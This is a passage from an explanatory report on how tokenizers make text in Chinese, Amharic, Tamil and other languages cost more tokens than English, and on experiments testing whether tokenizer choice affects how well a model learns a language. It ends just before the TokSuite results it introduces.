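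A language's script often matters more than its number of speakers. CLEAR's example is Asturian, a small language of northern Spain that doesn't appear in the statistics of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. It still needs relatively few tokens because it shares the Latin alphabet with English and many word parts with Italian and other Romance languages. Shared letters may help even when languages are unrelated. A vocabulary that Camara built from Portuguese lowered the premium for Guarani and Quechua by about 24 percent compared with the worldwide tokenizers, though neither language is related to Portuguese. Part of that drop may come from English, which probably needs more tokens with a Portuguese vocabulary.

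Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also need more tokens than English. In *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) sent the same 3,000 sentences to twelve new models from nine companies and recorded the billed token counts. Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Finnish took more tokens than English on all twelve. Swedish took 32 to 68 percent more, and Finnish up to twice as many. In GPT-6.1's vocabulary, for example, "meeting" is one token, while its Swedish equivalent *mötet* is two, *mö* and *tet*.

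### Where Chinese stands

The number of tokens Chinese text needs now depends mainly on the model. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, tested more than 50 models on grammar and translation in 30 languages and also counted tokens. They joined each language's sentences, which professional linguists had written, into one long message, sent it to each model and read the number of input tokens from the reply. This works even for companies that keep their tokenizers secret, such as Anthropic.

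For each family, their table gives the number of English characters per token and how many times as many tokens a character takes in other languages as in English. Dividing the first number by the second gives the characters per token in the other language. For example, GPT-5 averages 4.8 characters per token in English, and a Chinese character takes 3.8 times as many tokens as an English one, so Chinese averages 4.8 / 3.8, or about 1.3 characters per token.

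A Chinese text has far fewer characters than its English translation, so Chinese costs less than 3.8 times as much as English. Dung Kai-cheung's sentence about the man who studied technology, for example, has 20 characters in Chinese and 76 in English, a ratio of about one quarter. The table's last column assumes one third, a more cautious figure for ordinary prose.

| Family | Characters per token, English | Characters per token, Chinese | Tokens per 1,000 Chinese characters | Rough premium for Chinese |
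|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi | 4.7 | 1.9 | 530 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 to V4 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 570 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 and 3.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 610 | 0.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 640 | 1.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 670 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 700 | 1.1 |
| Gemini and Gemma | 4.4 | 1.4 | 730 | 1.1 |
| Seed 2.0 (ByteDance) | 4.2 | 1.4 | 740 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 750 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 790 | 1.3 |
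| Mistral | 4.6 | 1.1 | 890 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.7 and 4.8 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1,100 | 1.1 |
| Claude 4.5 and 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 1,120 | 1.6 |

The token counts may be off by a few percent because the published numbers have only one decimal place. The premiums are less certain. If Chinese needed only a quarter as many characters as English, every premium would be a quarter lower, and Chinese would be slightly cheaper than English with GPT-5.

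The ranking by token count doesn't depend on that assumption, since every model received the same Chinese sentences. The five most compact tokenizers all come from Chinese companies. Claude uses about twice as many tokens as Kimi for the same text, averaging more than one token per character.

GPT-4o's tokenizer matched Qwen 3's on web pages but needs about a quarter more tokens on these sentences, which were written to test grammar. This fits the suspicion that spam, telephone numbers and prices explain its good result on web pages, since the test sentences contain no spam and presumably few telephone numbers or prices.

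The choice of tokenizer matters even more for languages with less text online. Khmer, the language of Cambodia, averages 2.0 characters per token with Google's tokenizer and 0.35 with Mistral's, nearly a sixfold difference on the same sentences. Mistral's tokenizer uses about 2.9 tokens per Khmer character, and each character has three bytes, so it encodes almost every byte as a separate token.

### What the extra tokens do to a bill

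One of CLEAR's examples is a sentence that takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam (a language of southern India) and 78 in Amharic. At a fixed price per token, the price ratios follow directly. So does the number of such sentences that would fit into a context window of 128,000 tokens:

| Language | Tokens | Price compared with English | Sentences that fit | Share of the English capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
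| English | 13 | 1 | 9,846 | 100% |
| Malayalam | 26 | 2 | 4,923 | 50% |
| Amharic | 78 | 6 | 1,641 | 17% |

For an Amharic user, then, the window holds as much as one of about 21,300 tokens would for an English user.

Real bills are more complicated, because companies charge separately for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model writes):

bill = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

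Output usually costs several times as much per token. Suppose a company charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and a customer wants a summary of a document. In English, the document has 1,000 tokens and the summary 300. If Amharic takes six times as many of both, the possible combinations cost:

| Document | Summary | Input cost | Output cost | Total | Compared with English |
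|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 0.2¢ | 0.3¢ | 0.5¢ | 1 |
| Amharic | English | 1.2¢ | 0.3¢ | 1.5¢ | 3 |
| English | Amharic | 0.2¢ | 1.8¢ | 2.0¢ | 4 |
| Amharic | Amharic | 1.2¢ | 1.8¢ | 3.0¢ | 6 |

The full factor of six applies only if all the text is in Amharic. Many programs send a long set of English instructions with every request, and those cost the same whatever language the user speaks. Some models also add a fixed number of tokens to each request. When Burkert and colleagues sent sentences one at a time, the added tokens sometimes equaled the number in the sentence. If a model added 13 tokens to CLEAR's sentence, the English version would have 26 tokens and the Amharic version 91, a ratio of 3.5. The gap may therefore be smaller than the premium suggests for short chat messages, but match it for long documents.

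Response time depends mostly on the length of the output, because a model processes its input largely in parallel but generates its output one token at a time. At 50 tokens per second, the English summary would take 6 seconds and the Amharic one 36, whatever the document's language. Petrov and colleagues point out that delays like this matter for real-time uses such as emergency services.

Doubling the number of tokens in a text multiplies the cost and time of training by between two and four. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every other, so the number of comparisons quadruples, while the rest of the work only doubles. The factor approaches four only for very long texts. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also links higher token counts to lower accuracy, gives the worst case, a fourfold increase, as the general result.

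Running out of room in the context window can make a service worse even if customers use it for free. Pratyush Choudhury, co-founder of an Indian venture fund for AI companies, gave Rest of World the example of a tutoring program. To teach well, it has to keep track of a student's mistakes and the explanations the student has already heard. In a language that needs many more tokens for the same text, that history fills the window sooner, and the program has to drop or shorten the older lessons.

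Solatorio, Vicente and colleagues (2024), at the World Bank, combined token counts with data on languages and national incomes. They found that speakers of languages used in low-income and lower-middle-income countries pay more to use OpenAI's models through its API.

### When the premium falls because English gets worse

A premium is a ratio to the English token count, so it also falls when English needs more tokens. This happened with Claude, whose versions 4.7 and 4.8 use a different tokenizer from 4.5 and 4.6. Burkert and colleagues measured a drop in the English average from 4.2 characters per token to 3.1, which means the same English text takes about 35 percent more tokens.

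Alibaba also changed its tokenizer between Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.6. For each language, the table shows the number of tokens per character relative to English before and after each change, and how the actual number of tokens for the same text changed.

| Language | Claude, relative to English | Claude, tokens for the same text | Qwen, relative to English | Qwen, tokens for the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
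| English | 1 | +35% | 1 | +7% |
| German | 1.4 → 1.5 | +45% | 1.3 → 1.1 | −10% |
| Chinese | 4.7 → 3.4 | about the same | 3.0 → 2.7 | −4% |
| Japanese | 4.1 → 3.0 | about the same | 3.2 → 2.6 | −13% |
| Korean | 4.6 → 3.4 | about the same | 3.4 → 2.5 | −21% |
| Thai | 3.9 → 2.9 | about the same | 2.7 → 1.4 | −45% |
| Khmer | 4.7 → 3.5 | about the same | 5.7 → 4.4 | −18% |

Alibaba's tokenizer now uses a fifth fewer tokens for Korean text, while Anthropic's uses as many as before. Relative to English, the Korean token count fell by about a quarter at both companies, but Anthropic's ratio fell only because its tokenizer now uses more tokens for English.

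Nearly all the additional tokens from Claude's newer tokenizer are in Latin script. The older tokenizer already averaged only about one character per token in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Khmer, so there was probably little left to split, while English tokens were much longer and could be split further.

Token counts for code also vary by tokenizer. Playcode, which sells an AI coding tool, ran one file of 2,888 characters through several tokenizers for *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*. The file took 681 tokens with GPT-5's tokenizer, 898 with Claude's old one and 1,178 with Claude's newest. Claude's newest tokenizer used 31 percent more tokens than its old one, close to the 35 percent increase for English sentences.

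Ratios to English are also unreliable for comparing companies. The newer Claude models need about 50 percent more tokens than Gemini for the same Chinese text, even though their ratios are almost equal. Relative to English, a Chinese character takes 3.4 times as many tokens with these Claude models and 3.2 times as many with Gemini.

### Prices, sentence length and falling costs

The cost of processing a text depends on both the number of tokens and the price per token, and a company whose tokenizer produces more tokens may charge less for each. Within one company's price list, the price per token is the same for Chinese and English, so the ratio of their costs equals the ratio of their token counts. A customer choosing between companies needs to compare token counts as well as prices, because a list of prices per million tokens doesn't show how many tokens each language needs. GPT-5 and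 Kimi need almost the same number of tokens for English, but GPT-5 needs about 50 percent more than Kimi for Chinese, and Kimi needs about 40 percent more than GPT-5 for Korean. If both charged the same per token, a customer writing in Chinese would save money with Kimi, and one writing in Korean would save money with GPT-5.

Another objection is that languages differ in length anyway. Some need more letters or more words to say the same thing, and translated sentences tend to be a little longer than original ones, which flatters English in a collection like FLORES-200. That explains some of the smaller premiums, but other tokenizers in Petrov and colleagues' study show how little it explains of the large ones:

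| Tokenizer | Built for | Result on the same sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | mainly English | French takes 1.6 times as many tokens as English |
| CamemBERT | French | English takes 1.2 times as many tokens as French |
| GPT-4 | mainly English | Chinese takes 1.9 times as many tokens as English |
| RoCBert | Chinese | English takes 2.6 times as many tokens as Chinese |
| GPT-4 | mainly English | Odia takes 12.5 times as many tokens as English |
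| MuRIL | Indian languages | Odia takes 1.2 times as many tokens as English |

Odia sentences are the same length in both rows, so their length can account for a premium of at most 1.2 if MuRIL treats the two languages equally. Almost all the rest of GPT-4's premium of 12.5 comes from its vocabulary. This comparison can't establish how many tokens a language ought to need, because MuRIL covers only English and a group of Indian languages, and a vocabulary for 200 languages couldn't give each of them as much room.

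Falling prices are the strongest reason to worry less about the extra cost. If Amharic takes six times as many tokens as English and a company cuts its price per token to a sixth, an Amharic speaker pays what an English speaker paid before the cut. Larger context windows help in the same way. A window of a million tokens holds as much Amharic as a window of about 167,000 tokens holds English, and many English speakers had smaller windows than that a few years ago. For someone who asks a few questions a day, the extra cost may already be too small to notice.

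Businesses have more reason to care, since their competitors benefit from the same price cuts. CLEAR compares a start-up in Bengaluru with a rival in Austin, Texas, which pays less for every prompt and answer. A lower price per token reduces the difference in dollars but not the ratio between the two companies' costs, and it doesn't make answers arrive sooner. AI use may also grow faster than prices fall, particularly as programs begin to carry out long tasks on their own, and the difference in dollars would then grow too.

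Better tokenizers reduce the ratio itself, and they have mostly solved the problem for Chinese. The Chinese premium fell from 3.2 with GPT-2 to 1.9 with GPT-4 and roughly 1.3 with GPT-5, and it is probably below 1 with several Chinese models. The premium for Amharic is 6.8, still higher than the Chinese premium was with GPT-2.

### Publishing costs by language

Choudhury told Rest of World that full equality between languages may be unrealistic but that large, lasting gaps call for an explanation. According to IT之家, he wants all major AI companies to publish results for each language, including the cost of completing equally difficult tasks, and to commit to measurable improvements for the languages they serve worst.

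Lundin and colleagues call for fair pricing, which is harder to define. A company could divide each bill by the language's premium, so that everyone pays the English price for the same content. But the extra tokens take more computing power, so the company would have to accept a lower profit or charge other customers more. Charging by the character instead of the token would make prices unfair in a different way. Petrov and colleagues note that some services already do this and that the cost of the same content still varies widely. A customer writing in Chinese would pay about a third of the English price, while one writing in Shan would pay for each mark above or below a letter.

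Publishing what each language costs avoids these problems because it doesn't change prices. The figures would have to include the actual number of tokens, since the premium alone would have made Claude's new tokenizer look like an improvement for Korean. They would also have to come from translations of the same text. Burkert and colleagues couldn't use such translations because they wanted sentences by native writers in all 30 languages. They considered having models translate a common English text but judged the translations into the least-resourced languages too poor.

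Human translations suitable for comparing token counts across languages already exist. FLORES-200 covers 200 languages, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is available in hundreds. A company could run its tokenizer over either text in minutes and list the token counts next to its prices. Customers can check the counts even when the tokenizer is secret, as Silfverström did by sending the sentences and reading the token counts on the bill.

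## Whether the tokenizer changes how well a model learns a language

Models tend to give worse answers in languages that need more tokens to encode the same content. A poor tokenizer may make a language harder to learn, or a shortage of text in that language may cause both problems. To separate these explanations, researchers have trained the same model many times, changing only the tokenizer. They found that the tokenizer does affect how well a model learns a language, and that Chinese is among the languages most affected. But a language can also have more tokens in the vocabulary than its training text can support.

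### Fertility and accuracy in 16 African languages

Lundin and colleagues gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, including Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu and Amharic. The questions covered five subjects, from elementary mathematics to international law. Ten of the models had tokenizers whose fertility the researchers could measure. For each of these models and each subject, they fitted a straight line through the results for the different languages:

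accuracy = a + b × fertility

For the largest version of Llama 3.1 on microeconomics questions, the line had an intercept (a) of 0.953 and a slope (b) of −0.185. It predicts that the model would answer 58 percent of the questions correctly in a language with two tokens per word and 40 percent in a language with three, compared with 25 percent from guessing.

All 50 lines sloped downwards. Twenty-four were statistically significant, and 12 remained so after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each additional token per word went with a drop of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. At the other extreme, the line for DeepSeek-R1 on general facts was almost flat.

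The fifty downward slopes are weaker evidence than fifty independent results would be, because every model was tested on the same languages and questions. A language with little text online is likely to be hard for all of them. The published statistics also imply 17 data points per line rather than 16, so the lines may include English or French, which served as baselines. Including either one would make the lines steeper, because both have few tokens per word and high accuracy.

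### How scarce text can cause both

If the tokenizer's training data contains little Zulu, few Zulu words become tokens and fertility is high. If the model's own training data also contains little Zulu, the model answers questions in Zulu badly, and the shortage of Zulu text has caused both problems.

Suppose the tokenizer had no effect on learning. A model might still average 1.5 tokens per word and 80 percent accuracy in a language with plenty of training text, and 3 tokens per word and 50 percent accuracy in a language with little. A line through these two points falls by 20 percentage points for each additional token per word, even though a better tokenizer would not raise either score. Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of the amount of training text.

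Their results for two DeepSeek models show how much scores can change without a new tokenizer. DeepSeek V3 and R1 share a vocabulary, so every question has the same number of tokens for both. In English, V3 scored 88 percent and R1 scored 90 percent. In the African languages, V3 averaged 54 percent and R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, averaged 67 percent. R1 still did 23 points worse in these languages than in English, and the tokenizer may be responsible for part of that gap.

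Turkish and similar languages build long words from many parts, each with its own meaning, and models tend to do worse on them than on languages like English. One explanation is that tokenizers cut these words in the wrong places. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) checked tokenizers for 22 languages and found no evidence for this. They found some evidence that the overall quality of tokenization matters, but the performance gap shrank most when the models had equal amounts of training text.

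"Equal" here must mean equal content, not equal file size, because languages need different numbers of bytes to express the same content. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the gap becomes much smaller after adjusting for token sequence length and each language's share of the vocabulary.

### Early experiments with different tokenizers

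A direct way to test whether the tokenizer matters is to train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers. Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023) did this in *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, using 24 tokenizers and models of 2.6 billion parameters. They trained half of the tokenizers, and the models that used them, on English text only, and the other half on English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. They varied the algorithm, the software library and the vocabulary size, which ranged from 33,000 to 100,000 entries. They also trained one English and one multilingual model with GPT-2's tokenizer, which OpenAI had built almost entirely from English text.

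Among the multilingual models, the one with GPT-2's tokenizer had the lowest average accuracy, 39.4 percent, and the best had 41.4 percent. Differences on single tasks were larger. On a French test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing would score 33 percent, the models scored between 37 and 49 percent.

An English tokenizer also made training on other languages more expensive. The computing cost of a word is

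cost per word = cost per token × fertility,

and for German documents the most expensive tokenizer cost 68 percent more per word than the cheapest. A larger vocabulary lowers fertility but raises the cost per token, because the model has to compute a probability for every entry. In this experiment, going beyond 50,000 entries always raised the cost per word.

Ali and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from English tokenizers as severe, but the average loss of two points is modest. They trained only one model per tokenizer, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Training all 26 models once already took about 59,000 GPU hours. They concluded that low fertility may be necessary for good results but doesn't guarantee them. None of the models was trained on Chinese.

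In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's treatment of a string changes when the string has its own token. Developers stop adding tokens at a chosen vocabulary size, so a string that just gets into the vocabulary is about as common as one that just misses it. If a model treats the two differently, the vocabulary is the likely cause. The models gave a string considerably more probability when it was one token than when the tokenizer split it, and the effect grew during training. Most of these models were small and trained only on English.

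### Bits per byte

Comparing models with different tokenizers requires a score that doesn't depend on how many tokens a text has. The usual choice is bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts a text.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. A probability of p costs −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a token with a probability of 1/64 costs six. Better predictions cost fewer bits. Adding up the cost of all tokens and dividing by the length of the text in bytes gives

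bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where B is the number of bytes and tᵢ is the i-th token. Developers usually track the average loss per token, with natural logarithms. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss per token / ln 2)

The two characters 大吉 ("great luck") take six bytes. Suppose one tokenizer has a single token for them and another splits them:

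| Tokens | Probabilities | Total bits | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 大吉 | 1/64 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 大, 吉 | 1/16, 1/4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 3 | 1 |

Both models assign the text the same probability, so their bits per byte are equal. But the model that uses two tokens has half as many bits per token, which makes it seem twice as good by that measure. Perplexity, the traditional score for language models, has the same flaw because it is 2 raised to the number of bits per token. Here it is 64 for the model that uses one token and 8 for the model that uses two. Arnett and Bergen used perplexity for part of their comparison, so some of the gap they measured may come from the score itself.

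Bits per byte can still mislead in comparisons between languages. *Apples to Apples?* (Yang, Wilcox and Arnett, 2026) tested 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages, with the same content in every language. Chinese always came last in bits per byte because Chinese sentences have few bytes, so the total number of bits is divided by a smaller number. The multilingual model BLOOM also appeared worst at Chinese among four languages, although Chinese had the second-largest share of its training data.

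The translated sentences in FLORES+, an updated version of FLORES-200, average 124 bytes in Chinese, 159 in German and 356 in Bengali. If a model needed 150 bits for each version of a sentence, it would score 1.21, 0.94 and 0.42 bits per byte, even though it predicted all three equally well. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing languages by the total bits needed for sentences with the same meaning. Bits per byte works well for comparing tokenizers on the same Chinese sentences, because the number of bytes stays the same.

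### One model with 54 tokenizers

In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut trained 123 models to measure how the tokenizer affects learning in 31 languages. The main comparison uses 54 models with 1.27 billion parameters each, which differ only in their tokenizers. Each was trained on 9.2 billion tokens from the same collection of text. The other models were trained to repeat some of these runs, try smaller sizes or test particular changes.

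English makes up 37 percent of the 25 gigabytes of training text, 30 other languages make up 33 percent, and mathematics and code make up the rest. Russian has 18 percent, Chinese 1.3 percent and Tamil less than 0.1 percent. The researchers trained 52 tokenizers and added those of Llama 3 and Mistral Nemo. The tokenizers all have about 128,000 entries but differ in algorithm, pretokenization, normalization, character encoding and the data used to train them.

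Meister and colleagues found that, in all 31 languages, the choice of tokenizer changed the score more than retraining the same model from a different random starting point did. Retraining typically changed the score for one language by 0.0023 bits per byte. The best tokenizer depended on the language, and 16 of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one. The average agreement between the rankings suggests that, for two tokenizers and two languages picked at random, the same tokenizer would be better in both languages only about 71 percent of the time.

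They also compared pairs of tokenizers that differ in one respect. The table shows some of the changes in bits per byte, averaged over the 31 languages. A positive number means worse predictions, and differences below about 0.003 may be due to chance.

| Change to the tokenizer | Change in bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Train it on English only | +0.039 |
| Use Unigram instead of BPE | +0.032 |
| Train it on only the six languages with the most text | +0.020 |
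| Train it on more code | +0.019 |
| Train it on only the 21 languages with the most text | +0.012 |
| Always separate punctuation marks | +0.005 |
| Use GPT-2's pretokenization instead of GPT-4o's | −0.002 |
| Add NFC normalization | −0.002 |

The data used to train the tokenizer clearly mattered more than the details of pretokenization and normalization. The Unigram result may be partly due to the software, since the implementation used here is known to perform worse than SentencePiece's.

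Replacing the tokenizer trained on six languages with the one trained on all 31 improved predictions in 30 languages, while the change in English was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why Chinese is so sensitive

Chinese had the widest spread, with a standard deviation of 0.062 bits per byte across the 54 tokenizers, about 27 times the typical effect of a new random start. Most Chinese characters take three bytes, so this is nearly 0.19 bits per character. A model whose tokenizer is one standard deviation worse than another gives the correct character about 12 percent less probability on average.

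Leaving Chinese out of the tokenizer-training data did much more damage. Meister and colleagues compared a tokenizer trained only on English with three others, trained on the six languages with the most model training text, on 21 languages and on all 31. A language's penalty is its average score with the tokenizers that left it out minus its average score with those that included it. The penalty for Chinese was 0.264 bits per byte, three times the second-largest, 0.088 for Korean. For a three-byte character, a penalty of 0.264 bits per byte means that the model gives the correct character 58 percent of the probability it would otherwise get.

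The penalties for Chinese and Korean come from comparing different tokenizers. Chinese has the sixth-largest share of the model's training data, so every tokenizer except the English-only one included it. Korean has a very small share, and only the tokenizer trained on all 31 languages included it. It is fairer to compare Chinese with Russian, Spanish, German and French, which the same tokenizers included. Their penalties averaged about 0.018, and the penalty for Chinese was nearly 15 times as large.

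The writing system probably explains most of this difference. A tokenizer trained on English has tokens for most of the letters and many of the word parts in Spanish, French and German. Russian uses a different alphabet, but it has only 33 letters. Chinese has thousands of characters, and the tokenizer splits most of them into bytes.

The English-only tokenizer made predictions worse in nearly every language. Part of this penalty comes from training on less text, rather than from the tokens being harder to learn. The tokenizer cuts Chinese into more tokens, and each model trained on a fixed number of tokens, so its training covered less Chinese text. Across the 30 languages other than English, models typically trained on 18 percent less text in a language when their tokenizer had left that language out.

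### Bengali and Tamil under another measure

Chinese has the widest spread in bits per byte, but Bengali and Tamil have wider spreads in bits per sentence. An average Chinese sentence has 124 bytes, so the Chinese spread of 0.062 bits per byte comes to 7.7 bits per sentence. A Bengali sentence has 356 bytes, so a spread of 0.022 bits per byte would match that. Bengali's actual spread per byte was larger than 0.022 and second only to that of Chinese.

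Bits per sentence is the better measure here because the sentences have the same content in every language. Chinese still ranks third out of 31 languages, even though it has far more training text than the two ahead of it.

Most languages with that much text depend less on the tokenizer. Languages with a larger share of the model's training data tend to have a smaller spread, with a correlation of −0.52. The correlation strengthens to −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which put no spaces between words. Measuring in bits per sentence hardly changes either number.

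The correlation between languages has the same weakness as in the African study, because languages with little text differ in other ways too, and many of those tested here have their own scripts. Whether a language uses the Latin alphabet explained 17 percent of the differences in spread, compared with 8 percent for its share of the data. Results for languages with little text also varied more between random starts, which may have widened their spread. The experiment shows that changing the tokenizer affects these languages, but not that a shortage of text makes them sensitive.

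### More tokens for languages with little text

Meister and colleagues found that giving the 15 languages with the least text a larger share of the tokenizer's training data led to worse predictions for those languages. This happened in all five pairs of tokenizers they compared. In each pair, one tokenizer learned from the 30 languages other than English in proportion to the amount of text available, and the other learned from equal amounts of each.

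They then reversed the proportions, giving the most tokenizer training text to the languages with the least text in the model's training data. Tamil received the largest share. The model with this tokenizer was trained on about the same total amount of text, measured in bytes, as the reference model. In the table, positive numbers again mean worse predictions. The last column shows results for models trained on a larger collection so that no document was repeated.

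| Language | Change with repeated data | Change without repeated data |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |
| Average of 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

Tamil got more tokens of its own, but the model's predictions became worse for Tamil than for any other language. Without repeated data, predictions worsened about half as much, and Chinese had the largest rise, 0.14. The Chinese result is easier to explain, because the reversed proportions had reduced the share of Chinese in the tokenizer's training data.

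Meister and colleagues suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn good embeddings for the new tokens. The new tokenizer used only 38 percent as many tokens per Tamil word as the old one, so its tokens were longer and each appeared in fewer contexts. A model trained on the same documents two or three times may memorize those contexts instead of learning how the token behaves in general. The smaller rise without repeated data fits this explanation.

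Other checks fit the explanation of poorly learned embeddings less well. With fewer tokens per word, the model also trains on fewer Tamil tokens, but when the researchers added enough Tamil text to make up for this, about two-thirds of the rise remained. If poorly learned embeddings were the main problem, the rarest tokens should account for most of the damage, but they accounted for at most 14 percent. Even for Tamil tokens that were in both vocabularies and appeared about equally often in training, the model needed 1.61 times as many bits with the new tokenizer.

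One possible reason is that these tokens are now harder to predict. When a vocabulary gains a token for a common phrase, the shorter tokens inside it no longer appear in that phrase, where they were easy to predict, and are left with the less predictable cases. The words around them also consist of tokens that the model has learned less well. The experiment did not test either effect directly.

The model's training collection contained only 17 megabytes of Tamil, or roughly six million characters. A commercial model's collection could contain a thousand times as much Tamil at the same percentage, and the new tokens would then appear far more often. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about adding tokens for a language with very little training text, but it doesn't show that large models should give Tamil fewer tokens.

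In a related test, four tokenizers were trained on a much larger set of languages, most of which were absent from the model's training data. Predictions for 183 of these absent languages became worse on average with all four tokenizers, by 0.20 to 0.42 bits per byte. Tokens for a language help only if the model also has text to learn them from. Meister and colleagues recommend starting with tokenizer training data in proportion to the text available in each language, and testing any departure from those proportions.

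### Compact tokens and the amount of text

A text split into fewer tokens takes less computation to process, but a tokenizer that does this doesn't necessarily help a model learn. In the main comparison, models whose tokenizers averaged more bytes per token tended to make better predictions, but they also read more text in training. With a budget of 9.2 billion tokens, a model reads about 37 gigabytes of text, including repetitions, if its tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token, and about 32 gigabytes if it averages 3.5.

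Meister and colleagues therefore estimated how much the additional text improved predictions and subtracted that effect. Separate training runs gave them four estimates, and the link between compactness and better predictions remained statistically significant only when they used the smallest. Some earlier studies that favoured compact tokenizers may have measured the benefit of additional text.

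Under all four estimates, models whose tokenizers split more characters across tokens made worse predictions, even after accounting for the amount of text. High fertility also remained linked to worse predictions. The tokenizers differ in several ways, so these correlations can't prove that splitting characters causes worse predictions, but they are consistent with the large penalty for Chinese with the English-only tokenizer.

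A more compact tokenizer lets a developer with a fixed computing budget and plenty of text train the model on more Chinese. If the developer has only a limited amount of Chinese text and will use all of it anyway, compactness saves computing time but doesn't give the model any new text to learn from.

The most compact tokenizer may not make the best use of computing power either. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Washington, found that the best number of bytes per token differs from what BPE usually produces, varies between languages, and falls as the computing power used for training increases. A tokenizer that suits a small experimental model may therefore have tokens that are too long for a large one.

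### From small models to large ones

Meister and colleagues' main models all have 1.27 billion parameters and vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens. A smaller vocabulary has less room, so giving Tamil more tokens would take more away from Chinese. A larger one has room for more tokens in both languages, but the model needs enough text to learn each token. The experiment can't show how these effects balance at other sizes.

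Some evidence suggests that results from small models can predict which tokenizer will be better for somewhat larger ones. In *Beyond Text Compression*, Lotz and colleagues (2025) found that results from models with 350 million parameters reliably predicted those from models with 2.7 billion. The choice of tokenizer mattered more for tasks in several languages than for English. Lotz and colleagues did not test larger models, which they note may need larger vocabularies.

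For Chinese, the ranking of tokenizers is less certain than the size of the differences between them. Meister and colleagues retrained 11 models without repeated data. Averaged over all languages, the new ranking was almost the same as the old one (correlation 0.93). For Chinese alone, the correlation was −0.11, the lowest of any language, so the ranking with repeated data did not predict the ranking without it. The Chinese results of the main comparison are therefore a poor basis for choosing a tokenizer when developers have plenty of Chinese text.

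Models that predict text better also don't always answer questions better. The models were too small and trained on too little text to do well on most tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the best Chinese score was 37 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing. Models with better predictions did somewhat better on a test of cause and effect in seven languages, but not on general-knowledge questions from TokSuite. Scores on a grammar test differed more clearly between models, but such tests often cover subject-verb agreement, which Chinese doesn't have.

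Developers can't train dozens of large models to choose a tokenizer, so Meister and colleagues measured nine properties of each tokenizer, such as compactness and how often it splits characters, without training a language model. They used a simple statistical model to predict from these measurements which of two tokenizers would lead to better average predictions. It was right 74 percent of the time with one value of each property per tokenizer, and 89 percent with separate values for each language. On a smaller set of tokenizers, training a small model with each one and comparing the scores identified the better tokenizer 83 to 88 percent of the time.

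## Traditional characters, pinyin, typing errors and other changes in how text is written

People write the same Chinese word in several ways, and a tokenizer can turn each into a different sequence of tokens. "To study" is 学习 in simplified characters, 學習 in traditional ones and *xue xi* in pinyin without tones. The word may also contain a zero-width space, an invisible character that marks a possible line break on web pages and gets copied with the text. The table shows the bytes of each version and how a hypothetical tokenizer with a single token for 学习 might split them.

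| Version | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 229 173 166 228 185 160 | 学习 |
| Traditional | 229 173 184 231 191 146 | 學, 習 |
| Pinyin | 120 117 101 32 120 105 | x, ue, " xi" |
| Simplified, with a zero-width space in the middle | 229 173 166 226 128 139 228 185 160 | 学, zero-width space, 习 |

No two versions share a token. The simplified versions look identical on screen, but the invisible character keeps the tokenizer from using its token for 学习. The model can treat the versions alike only if it learned from its training text that they mean the same thing.

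### Fourteen models and 40 questions

TokSuite (Altıntaş and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested how models with different tokenizers handle changes in how text is written, whereas the experiments on learning used ordinary text. The researchers trained 14 models with the same architecture and about a billion parameters each, not counting embeddings, but gave each a different existing tokenizer. Tokens that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same embedding. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and 15 billion each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

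Most of the tokenizers come from well-known models, such as GPT-4o, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2. The two unusual ones are Google's ByT5 tokenizer, which has no learned vocabulary and turns every byte into a token, and the open-source TokenMonster, which has 32,000 entries learned only from English text.

The test starts from 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as how many days a week has. Altıntaş and colleagues kept only questions that more than 70 percent of the models answered correctly. Native speakers translated them from English into the other four languages and rewrote them as people might type them, with spelling mistakes, missing accents, slang or the wrong keyboard. The Chinese part has 485 items and 18 kinds of change. The whole test has 4,941 items, including additional questions on arithmetic and science.

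The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on rewritten questions) / accuracy on original questions

A model that answers 32 of the 40 original questions correctly and 24 of the rewritten ones has a drop of (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.80 = 0.25. A negative number means that it did better on the rewritten questions. These are the results for some of the tokenizers:

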